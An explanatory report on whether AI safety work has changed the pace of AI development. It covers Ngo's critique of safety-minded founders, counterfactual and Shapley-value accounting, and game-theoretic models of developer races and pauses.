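# Does AI safety work change the pace of AI development? Counterfactual impact, competition between developers, and the limits of induction from past cases

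## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the effort to reduce the risk of severe harm from artificial intelligence through research, policy work and advocacy. Several people who took up this cause early also helped build the companies that now compete to make the most capable AI systems. Shane Legg gave talks on the dangers of advanced AI before co-founding DeepMind, now part of Google. Dario Amodei was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, then led work to scale up language models at OpenAI before leaving to co-found Anthropic. The dispute over whether safety work changes the pace of AI development grew out of this overlap.

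The simplest form of the charge is that people who feared a race to build powerful AI helped found the companies now racing, and so may have hastened what they feared. *What just happened?* (Ngo 2026) makes this case at length. Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and he counts himself among those who got it wrong. He says safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all built larger language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) and then trained them to give answers people liked. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, by the blogger henryaj, makes a similar charge and dwells on Amodei's push to train one OpenAI model on ten thousand chips at once.

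People who reject the charge, or part of it, usually give one of four replies. The first is that competitors would have done the same things soon afterwards. The second is that fast early progress uses up the easy gains, so later progress is slower. The third is that the extra speed was worth it because it put careful people in the lead. The fourth is that, whatever effect safety work had when few people took powerful AI seriously, one more safety researcher today makes little difference to the pace, because the industry is already committed to building it.

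In response to the point about competitors, Ngo argues that the rivals who might have launched something like ChatGPT first were largely safety-minded researchers too, and that they were justifying their own work by pointing to everyone else.

### Four questions in one

The charge and the replies run together four questions that can have different answers:

1. Did past safety efforts change the pace of AI development?
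2. If they did, by how much?
3. Would one more researcher, project or grant change the pace today?
4. Is a faster pace worse?

This report is about the pace of AI development (questions 1 to 3). It discusses whether faster development is good or bad only where an argument depends on it.

A bare "yes" to question 1 is easy to justify. A group of people who helped to start several of the leading companies almost certainly changed something, and even a one-week change would make the "yes" true. Most of the disagreement is about the size of the change, because speed-ups of a week, a year and five years would call for very different conclusions.

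A large effect in the past doesn't settle what happens now, either. When hardly anyone in machine learning expected human-level AI, safety-minded people made up a large share of those trying to build it, and one person could change a company's direction. If their share has since shrunk, one more of them may matter much less. That argument depends on conditions having changed, and it needs evidence beyond the field's growth.

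The last question is also separate from the others, because two people can largely agree about pace and still disagree about whether anyone should change jobs. An exchange under Ngo's post shows this. Ngo argues that people who reliably bring about the opposite of their stated aims should not have great power, though he is not confident that speeding AI up was bad for the world. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team (which works on ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard to check directly) replied that many of Ngo's examples of alignment research raising the commercial value of AI "seem right", but disputed that the work had, on balance, made things worse.

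Running the questions together also makes it easy to judge benefits and harms by different standards. Another commenter there complained that people who defend speeding up count the good effects of their work as things that would not otherwise have happened, but treat the bad effects as inevitable. The complaint has force. If a rival would have released the same product three months later, it might also have produced some of the same benefits then, so the same test has to apply to both benefits and harms.

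### Safety work and capabilities work

*Safety work* means research, policy work or advocacy meant to reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. One part of it is *alignment*, research on making AI systems do what people intend. *Capabilities work* makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its motive. The definitions overlap on purpose, so work that is meant to reduce risk and also makes AI systems able to do more counts as both. *Safety-motivated people* are those who say reducing AI risk is a main reason for their work, whichever kind they do.

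A *developer* is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the *frontier*, the most capable AI systems at a given time. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as AGI. People often say an event "shortened timelines" when they mean it brought AGI closer, but a forecast can change without any change in the technology. The pace of development depends on when systems actually reach a given ability, and an effect on pace is a change in that date.

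Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions, shows why a piece of work can belong under both headings. After its first training, a language model only continues text. If asked for a letter to a landlord, it may carry on with three more requests for letters, because lists of requests are common in the text it learned from. To fix this, researchers show people several answers to the same request and ask which they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the second model.

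For a safety researcher, this is a small, early case of the alignment problem, because the system could write the letter but did not do what the user wanted. The same training can also teach a model to refuse to help with a crime. For a company, the training turns a curiosity into a product. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that the models before this training "were not that compelling to talk to". The researcher's motive doesn't change the effect on sales, since someone who wants only safety and someone who wants only revenue could run the same training on the same model.

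The Anthropic team leader thinks it is "basically inevitable" that progress in alignment speeds up commercial use, which in turn speeds up capabilities, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. For example, a model that ignores what its user asked for is misaligned and hard to sell. But the team leader also says that intelligence is still by far the main thing developers compete on. If that is right, alignment methods account for only part of the commercial boom, and probably not the largest part.

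How work is sorted into safety and capability also affects the statistics. Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a September Reuters story carried by KSL. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. The company called these figures conservative because it counted computing power that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Counting it as safety work would give a higher share. Ngo has given up on the distinction and wants people to stop using "alignment research" as a rallying cry. Judging pace doesn't require giving up the distinction. RLHF can count as both kinds of work, and the open question is how it affected the pace of AI development.

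### How safety work could change the pace

Safety work, and safety-motivated people, could speed AI up in several ways:

- They found developers, or bring existing ones skills and convictions they lacked.
- They invent methods that make models usable, and the sales pay for larger models.
- They draw attention, since a warning that AGI is near also tells engineers and governments that it is possible.
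- They attract talent to the field, and some of those people move on to capabilities work.
- They bring in money, as donors to developers or as investors in them and their suppliers.
- They lobby to remove shortages, for instance by making US visas easier to get for AI researchers.

They could also slow it down:

- They withhold results that would help others to build stronger systems.
- They persuade a developer to delay a release, as Anthropic did when it held back its first chatbot in 2022.
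- They win regulation or international agreements that limit what developers may do.
- They redirect talented people who would otherwise have done capabilities work.

The same person can appear on both lists. In July 2026, staff of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support joint action between countries to control the pace of automated AI development. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) reports that the letter had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta at publication, including Amodei. The letter is a request, so it will not slow development unless a government or a company acts on it.

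The two lists are also hard to compare because speeding up AI development leaves more of a record, such as a new company or a popular product, than deciding not to write a paper. A commenter on Ngo's post, from a Prague research group called Alignment of Complex Systems, recalled that at a retreat in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think on and wrapping them in software that would let them carry out longer tasks. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group wrote nothing about them and worked on other things. The commenter wrote that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and that the group had trouble with funding and with keeping people.

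A history based on papers and products will therefore leave out some of the slowing, though it is hard to know how much. Another commenter noted that anyone can claim not to have done something, and both of the group's ideas became standard practice anyway. The group's silence may have delayed them slightly or not at all.

### The frontier in late 2026

The three companies in Ngo's history are also the three leading developers. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines results on coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, the highest of 74 models, according to the firm's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered in second place in mid-November, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence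 Index* (2026).

The order depends partly on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. The order also changes quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in late October, Opus 5.5 led, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model had 50 points. Three weeks later, Google had a model ahead of Opus 5.5.

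Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap as the number of days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

A leading company could have sped up development by more than 93 days, because the followers learn from the leaders' products and published methods and might have been much slower without a leader to learn from. The followers also look further behind when the gap is measured in index points. With the new tests that Artificial Analysis added in October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one went from 3 points to 12.

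AI systems now do a good part of the research themselves. In June, *When AI builds itself* described how Anthropic was handing a growing share of AI development to AI. According to figures Anthropic gave in September, reported by KSL, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from 1% in March, and works alongside people on more than 90% of it. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

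OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), also in September, that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI figures from November showing that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of one kind of complex coding task.

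AI can do a large share of the work without making it much faster. If AI does half the tasks and people remain the bottleneck on the other half, the work as a whole may go only a little faster. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described the company's research as significantly faster with AI help but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Automation makes it even harder to separate safety work from capabilities work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety research problem and left them to propose hypotheses, run experiments and share their findings. After 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 in computing costs, they had recovered 97% of the performance gap they were asked to close. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of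 its own code*.

OpenAI gives this kind of result as a reason to build automated researchers, since an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Ngo draws the opposite lesson. He argues that training a model to be good at alignment research is very close to training it to be good at AI research in general, so he expects such work to speed up AI's self-improvement far more than its supporters think. Both sides agree that the skills overlap, but neither has shown how far a developer could improve one without the other.

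## Measuring the difference one actor makes

Saying that a company sped up AI development means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines an agent's *counterfactual impact* as the value of the world minus the value of the world without that agent. Sempere was addressing a debate among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Much of the writing on this problem comes from them.

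For pace, the value can simply be a date. Choose a level of ability, such as a chatbot that people will pay for, or AGI. Then:

*impact on pace = the date AI reaches that level without the action − the date AI reaches it with the action*

A company that brings AGI forward from June 2031 to January 2031 has an impact of five months, and one that delays AGI has a negative impact.

An actor's effect on the pace of AI development depends on the milestone used to measure it. A popular product might bring the next product forward by a year but AGI by only a week, so the claim that it "sped AI up by a year" is unclear unless the speaker says which date moved.

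An actor's measured effect also depends on the *baseline*, which is what one assumes would have happened without the action. No one can observe the baseline, and "without the action" can mean several things. If OpenAI had never existed, its engineers would still have worked somewhere, perhaps at Google. If OpenAI had existed but kept ChatGPT private for a year, the same engineers might have kept improving it. These baselines give different estimates of OpenAI's effect, and two people could argue about that effect for a long time before noticing that they had assumed different baselines.

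### Replacement

*Replacement* means that if one actor doesn't do something, another will, perhaps later. This limits the first actor's impact. If a second company would have released an equally good product six months later, the first company brought the product forward by only six months, even if the product would have taken much longer with nobody else working on it.

Six months on one product need not mean six months for the whole field, though. While customers wait for the second company's version, chip makers keep designing chips, and researchers carry on with everything that doesn't depend on the product. Once the second version arrives, the field has some catching up to do, but probably less than six months of it. A rough estimate is:

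*shift in a later date = lead over the next actor × share of later progress that waited on that step*

Suppose the lead is six months. If half of the later progress towards AGI has to wait for the product, AGI comes three months sooner. If a tenth has to wait, AGI comes about 18 days sooner. The share that has to wait would be close to 1 if, say, every later advance needed bigger data centres and investors refused to pay for them until the product was selling.

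Researchers can get some evidence about the lead, for example from what rivals had working in private at the time. The share of the lead that carries over to later dates is mostly guesswork, so a good estimate of the lead gives only an upper limit on how far a later date could have moved. Even that limit assumes that rivals keep to their own timetables, and a release that makes them hurry can move later dates by more than its lead.

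Replacement also happens inside companies. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, commenting under *What just happened?*, noted that a company can often move researchers who aren't mainly motivated by safety onto alignment work that improves its products. If a safety researcher refuses to make a chatbot follow instructions, the company may therefore take an engineer off another project to do it, delaying that project instead of the chatbot. How much the refusal slows the company depends on what the engineer was doing before.

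The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, applied the idea to jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He argued that taking a lucrative but morally dubious job and giving the money away could be better than working for a charity, partly because someone else would otherwise do the dubious job. A year later, 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded, told its readers that it had overemphasized replaceability. One more applicant adds to the supply of workers, so the employer may get someone better or hire one more person than it would have. Replacement is weak at a developer that is short of good engineers and would rather leave a post empty than lower its standards.

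Safety researchers can also claim less good from their work if someone else would have done it. Developers have their own reasons to fix faults that customers and managers can see, so a researcher who fixes one early may only have saved the company a few months. A commenter under *What just happened?* argued that the easier a problem is to see, the more other people make up for any neglect of it, and the less difference one person's work makes.

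### An example with three developers

Suppose developer A releases a new kind of model at month 0. If A had held back, B would have released one at month 6. If both had held back, C would have released one at month 9. The three models are equally good, and each developer sticks to its own schedule whatever the others do. Real developers adjust their schedules in response to rivals, but fixed dates make the arithmetic easier to follow.

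| Who goes ahead | Date of the first release |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | month 0 |
| A and C | month 0 |
| B and C | month 6 |
| C alone | month 9 |

An actor's *marginal effect* is the difference it makes given what everyone else is set to do. A's marginal effect is 6 months, because without A the first release would come at month 6. B's is 0, because A has already released by the time B is ready.

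Now suppose safety-motivated people run A and B, and C is an ordinary company. The *group effect* of the safety-motivated people is the difference between the actual world and one in which none of them acted, which is 9 months. Their marginal effects add up to only 6 months. The other 3 months are the gap between B's date and C's. Either A or B is enough to prevent that part of the delay, so it occurs only if both withdraw.

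The gap is widest if A and B are both ready at month 0. Each release then has a marginal effect of zero, although together they brought the model forward by 9 months.

Derek Parfit discussed this pattern in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. In one example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Neither shooter made a difference to whether the victim died, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody did any harm. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act alone makes no difference. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

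Parfit's test, which he wrote for moral questions, also works for dates. A alone accounts for the first 6 months of delay, because only A had to hold back for the world to wait until month 6. A and B together account for the 3 months from month 6 to month 9, because that further delay required both of them to hold back.

Philosophers of causation call it *preemption* when one cause produces an effect that another would otherwise have produced. In the standard example, which Ned Hall uses in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy plainly broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. Someone who argues that A didn't cause the new kind of model to exist, because B would have built it anyway, must also say that Suzy didn't cause the bottle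 to break.

One way to repair the theory is to treat a slightly later breaking as a different event, so that this particular breaking did depend on Suzy. David Lewis, who built the best-known counterfactual account of causation, considered this and rejected it because it makes anything that affects an event's timing one of its causes. If a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates, the full stomach slows the poison a little, but Lewis didn't want to say that the dinner caused the death. For a question about pace, the dinner does matter, because it delayed the death. Measuring dates therefore avoids much of the dispute about what caused what, since we can say that A brought the release forward by 6 months without deciding whether A caused the technology.

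Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object to marginal reasoning on related grounds. They argue that methods for assessing charities assume that benefits and harms vary smoothly with the scale of the work, and that this is false in many contexts. It is also false in the example, where removing B doesn't change the date if A goes ahead but moves it by 3 months if A has already been removed. Anyone who estimated a whole movement's effect by measuring B's effect under existing conditions and scaling it up would get zero.

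### Sharing out the nine months

If the actors' marginal effects don't add up to the 9 months, a method devised by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley can divide the 9 months into shares that do. An actor's share, called its *Shapley value*, is the average amount it adds when the actors arrive one at a time, taken over every possible order of arrival.

In the example, C alone would release at month 9, and A and B can arrive in two orders. If A comes first, it moves the release 9 months earlier, from month 9 to month 0, and B then adds nothing. If B comes first, it moves the release 3 months earlier, from month 9 to month 6, and A then adds the other 6. A's average is (9 + 6) ÷ 2 = 7.5 months and B's is (0 + 3) ÷ 2 = 1.5 months. Parfit's smallest groups give the same split if A gets credit for all of the first 6 months and A and B share the last 3 equally.

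The 7.5 and the 1.5 add up to 9 because Shapley values always sum to the total being divided. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists this among the method's attractions, along with equal credit for equal contributions. *shapley values an introductory example* shows both with a three-player card game. Two of the players hold different cards but add the same number of points to the team's hand, so they get the same value, and the three values sum to the hand's total of 300.

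The EA Forum entry also warns that people who measure impact by marginal effects can count the same impact twice. Suppose A could not have released its model without one particular donor. If either A or the donor were absent, the first release would slip to month 6, so each has a marginal effect of 6 months. Adding these effects gives 12 months of impact, though together A and the donor sped up the release by only 6. Summing marginal effects overstates the total impact when each actor is necessary and understates it when the actors can substitute for each other, and both situations are common in AI development.

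*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value where people cooperate. The Shapley value is a good way to divide credit or blame afterwards, but a poor guide to what to do next. A can move the date by 6 months if B goes ahead, or by 9 if B doesn't. The Shapley value averages these to 7.5, which is the right figure for A's decision only if B is equally likely to do either.

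Parfit also gave a case against deciding by shares. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. One of the four could instead save ten other people single-handed, and a fifth person is ready to take the empty place. The rescuer should save the ten, because then 110 people live instead of 100. But an equal share of the miners is 25 lives, so comparing shares favors staying on the platform. The Shapley value partly accounts for the spare rescuer by dividing the hundred lives among five possible helpers, but each still gets 20, which is more than 10 and so favors the same wrong choice.

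Shapley values also depend on which actors are counted. Suppose safety-motivated people turn out to run C as well, and the next developer, D, would release at month 15. Three developers now share 15 months. A gets 9.5, B gets 3.5 and C gets 2. A's share rises by 2 months although A did nothing differently.

### "Someone else will do it anyway"

People who work on something they consider risky often say that someone else will do it anyway. The example helps show which parts of this argument are right.

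A can truthfully say "someone would have done it", since B would release at month 6. But that only limits A's effect to 6 months. The effect would be zero only if someone else were ready with an equally good model on the same day. To conclude that its release made no difference, A has to say when someone else would have released, and people who make this argument often leave that out.

B is in a better position, since its marginal effect is zero, but it can be sure of that only afterwards. Suppose that, when B decides whether to build the model, it thinks there is an 80% chance that A will release at month 0 and a 20% chance that A will never release. If A never releases, B's model makes the technology available 3 months earlier than C's would. B's expected effect is therefore 20% of 3 months, or about 18 days. That may be small enough to accept, but Parfit also lists ignoring small chances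 as a mistake.

Ngo objects that, with ChatGPT, the "someone else" was largely other safety-minded researchers. In the example, A and B each pointed to the other as the "someone else", and the first real outsider was C, at month 9. In *What just happened?*, Ngo calls this a "colossal coordination failure", whatever else it was.

The objection is right about the group. If safety-motivated people were each other's replacements, each person's effect could be small while the group's effect was large, and nobody could have found the group effect by adding up what each person honestly reported. That doesn't mean any one of them could have regained the 9 months by resigning, because if A had quit alone, B would still have released at month 6.

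### Choosing for a wider group

Ngo accepts that a person may be right about marginal effects, but he doesn't trust people to judge them correctly. He compares arguments about marginal effects to an investor's plan to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The plan depends on what other investors will do, many of them have the same plan, and each one who acts on it makes the bubble bigger. In *What just happened?*, he proposes that people choose as if they were deciding for a considerably wider range of people than themselves.

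He gives six reasons. Two concern influence, since a person's choice helps set the field's norms and other people may copy it. Two concern the size of the stakes. Underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it, because one's actions then matter more than one thought, and someone who was right early about the risks of AGI is likely to be right about other things and so may have more effect than most. The remaining two don't require any influence. People who reason alike tend to decide alike, and some people hold, as Kant did, that one should act only on rules that everyone could follow.

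Ngo says that someone who followed the rule would be less likely to join a company they thought unethical, hoping to limit the damage, or to defend racing by arguing that the good guys should win. He calls the rule "quite blunt", especially for people in unusual positions, but would rather people apply it too often than too rarely.

The rule matters more when the choices are more closely linked. Suppose that if either A or B holds back, the other does too with probability *r*. A's expected effect is then 6 + 3*r* months, because A is sure of the first 6 months and gains the other 3 only if B also holds back. B's expected effect is 9*r* months, because B changes nothing unless A also holds back, in which case B's effect is the full 9 months. If *r* is 0.1, A's effect rises from 6 months to 6.3 and B's from 0 to 0.9. If *r* is 1, each has an effect of 9 months. The link therefore matters more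 for B, the follower, which also has the better excuse for going ahead.

One commenter under *What just happened?* thinks the links between people's choices are much weaker than Ngo supposes. The commenter compares causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, with functional decision theory, which treats people who reason in the same way as if they were making a single choice. They think functional decision theory may be right in the long run, but that people today can't model one another well enough for the two theories to give different advice very often. Ngo says elsewhere in the discussion that entanglement includes setting norms and policing who belongs to a coalition, as well as correlated reasoning.

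That answer works for the reasons that rest on norms and imitation, but it makes *r* an ordinary question of cause and effect, which requires evidence that some people held back because others did. Visibility must matter a good deal. A well-known founder who publicly refuses to build something might set an example, but the Prague research group that kept its ideas for more capable AI to itself in 2023 could hardly do so, because almost nobody knew about its decision. For most people deciding quietly about their own jobs, *r* is probably closer to 0 than to 1.

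The advice also depends on which wider group a person chooses for. An Anthropic employee who chooses on behalf of Anthropic gets different advice from one who chooses on behalf of all three leading companies. Another commenter had compared work that speeds up AI in the name of safety to throwing things on a bonfire and hoping it will eventually burn lower. Ngo replied that people disagree about what the bonfire is. On his account, safety staff at Anthropic think it is capabilities work at other companies, mainstream safety researchers think it is capabilities work anywhere, and campaigners for a pause also count everyone on good terms with the developers as part of it.

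The rule can even favour staying at a developer. A commenter who encourages people to work at the leading companies imagined that everyone worried about AI had left the field fifteen years ago. In that case, they argued, Google Brain, Facebook AI Research, NVIDIA and academics in many universities would have carried on. The heads of the leading companies would never have spoken about the danger, and people who warned lawmakers about it would have looked like outsiders. Another participant in the discussion noted that this argument uses Ngo's own method but reaches the opposite conclusion.

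The two sides nearly agree about pace, though. The same commenter says that progress would have been slower and less focused without the worried people, and so concedes that the group sped AI up. In the example, if A and B both hold back, they gain 9 months, but C takes the lead. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what C is like and how people use the extra time.

Other critics worry about the rule becoming a strict norm. Ngo wants people to treat appeals to counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by being willing to criticise an employer in public. One commenter agreed that such reasoning is hard and that rationalisation is probably common. But they preferred a community whose members earnestly try to work out what their actions would change, and sometimes fool themselves, to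 one whose norms rule out many plausibly good plans. A strict norm would rule out the reasoning of Parfit's rescuer, who saves ten extra people only by correctly concluding that someone else will stand on the platform.

Another commenter thought that a fear of rationalisation should push people towards marginal reasoning, because others can check work that uses standard economic methods much more easily than claims about whose choices are entangled with whose. This seems right about the methods, but a standard method doesn't help if nobody writes down the inputs, and people who say "someone else will do it anyway" usually don't say who or when. Ngo also proposes that people publicly state the beliefs a decision rests on and say so when those beliefs turn out to be wrong, which would supply the missing details. An example of such a belief is "B will release this by month 6". B's release date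 is a fair test of that belief if A holds back, but a weaker one if A goes ahead, because B may then change its plans.

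## How rivals respond when one developer speeds up or slows down

The three-developer example kept B's and C's release dates fixed whatever A did. But if investors double their stake in B because of A's release, B may release its next model months early, so what B "would have done anyway" depends on A. To measure A's effect, we have to compare how the whole race goes when A acts, including everyone's reactions, with how it would go if A didn't.

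When one developer changes its pace, rivals can match the change, ignore it or offset it. Suppose the leading developer brings its next model forward by two months. If rivals ignore this, that model arrives two months sooner and nothing else changes. If they match it by hurrying too, the leader comes under pressure to hurry again, and later models also arrive sooner. If they offset it by slowing down, for example by giving up on the frontier to sell cheaper models, the leader is under less pressure and may lose some of the two months it gained.

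The leading developer sets the frontier, so the effect of speeding up or slowing down depends on who does it. If the leader speeds up, the frontier moves immediately, but if it slows down, the frontier is held back only until the next developer catches up. A follower that speeds up doesn't move the frontier until it takes the lead, unless other developers speed up in response or learn from its work. The claim that a third-place company sped up AI is therefore a claim about how rivals reacted, or about *spillovers*, the progress that one developer's work enables others to make.

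### A race over safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions lower a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

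A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the team's *enmity* towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is small, a weak team can win by taking more risks.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick. Suppose nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own. A team that lowers *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth *se* to it. The cost is ε of extra disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

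*s* = μ / (*en*), or 1 if μ is at least *en*.

The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winning team's safety level, *s*. If each team knows only its own ability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the most able team always wins. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in ability over the second team. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its precautions to compete.

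With μ = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own ability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

In every column, teams are safest when they know nobody's ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to skimp on safety. With the lower enmity, though, teams that know everyone's ability are safer than teams that know only their own.

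Adding teams usually raises the risk as well, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The model doesn't specify when the AI arrives. If every team cuts its precautions by the same amount, the same team wins and a disaster becomes more likely, but the AI could arrive a week earlier or ten years earlier. Calculating a date would require knowing how many months each skipped precaution saves. The teams in the model also choose only once, can't learn from each other's work and can't drop out.

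### Races over speed

Several models from the past year let developers choose how fast to go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, a fraction of the maximum speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own ability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a rate β.

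If the danger above the threshold is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two cutoffs. When λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as safety does. When λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a race at full speed isn't stable, because a leader does better by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

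In the middle range, both firms would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader with a small head start slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces too, both are safe permanently. If the rival always races, the leader gives up its head start for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. This 1.5% loss is enough to make a profit-seeking firm race if it expects its rival to race. Two identical pairs of firms could therefore react to a slowdown in opposite ways, depending on what each firm expects its rival to do.

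Information also has a different effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Their firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so seeing each other's progress helps them hold back, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't respond to what they learn and only find out how close the race is. If one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms can hide its newest AI models for a while, it can build a lead before its rival notices. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if that delay is short.

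*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two competing states. In the model, states confident that superintelligence is possible are more likely to race, and moderate doubt makes a joint pause easier. If the model is right, an impressive product could speed up rivals just by removing their doubts.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how three companies react to one another when each decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if all three companies race, each spends 50% and the period lasts 18 months. If one rule binds all three and serves their joint interest, each spends 0.06% and the period lasts 69 months.

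If only one company cuts its share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. By the paper's formula for arrival dates, they finish after about 20 months. One company's near-total withdrawal delays the end of the period by only about two months, and all of that delay comes from the rivals' reductions. They cut back because, with one fewer competitor, each already has a better chance of winning the market and gains less from each extra month of head start.

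The other companies can also speed up after one company slows down slightly, if the commercial prize is less than three times what each company would be worth without it. The two months are an illustration, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other inputs to make racing companies spend 50%.

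### A six-month stop

Suppose a leader, L, and a rival, R, improve at the same speed, with R three months behind. Without a pause, L would reach some milestone at month 24 and R at month 27. Now suppose L stops for six months at month 0.

R catches up with L at month 3 and reaches the milestone at month 27, as it would have if L hadn't stopped. L restarts at month 6 and gets there at month 30. L's six-month stop therefore delays the milestone by three months. If R's speed doesn't change, the delay is the length of the stop or R's initial lag, whichever is shorter, so even a six-year stop would delay the milestone by only three months.

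The result changes if R reacts. In each row below, both developers run at their normal speeds once L restarts.

| What R does during the stop | Where R is when L restarts | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its normal speed | 3 months ahead | 3 months |
| Eases off to three-quarters speed | 1.5 months ahead | 4.5 months |
| Stops too | 3 months behind | 6 months |
| Speeds up by a quarter | 4.5 months ahead | 1.5 months |
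| Speeds up by half | 6 months ahead | none |

If L stops, its rival R might speed up because it can now win, or because L's customers and engineers move to R. If R then ran at more than one and a half times its normal speed, the milestone would arrive earlier than if L had continued.

R may also need L in order to keep up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower whose speed is *a* + δ*G*. Here *a* is the follower's own research, *G* is the gap between it and the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy and slows down. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

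ln(1 + *u*) / δ months,

where *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to home-grown progress at the moment of the halt.

Suppose R gets four-fifths of its progress from L. R's normal speed is 1 and the gap is three months, so *a* is 0.2, δ is about 0.27 and *u* is 4. R then needs six months to close the gap. It catches up just as L restarts, and the milestone is delayed by the full six months.

If the rival, R, gets only half its progress from the leader, L, it catches up 4.2 months into L's pause and is almost a month ahead when L restarts. Once ahead, R has nobody to follow and moves at only half speed, so L passes it again within two months and the milestone still slips by six months.

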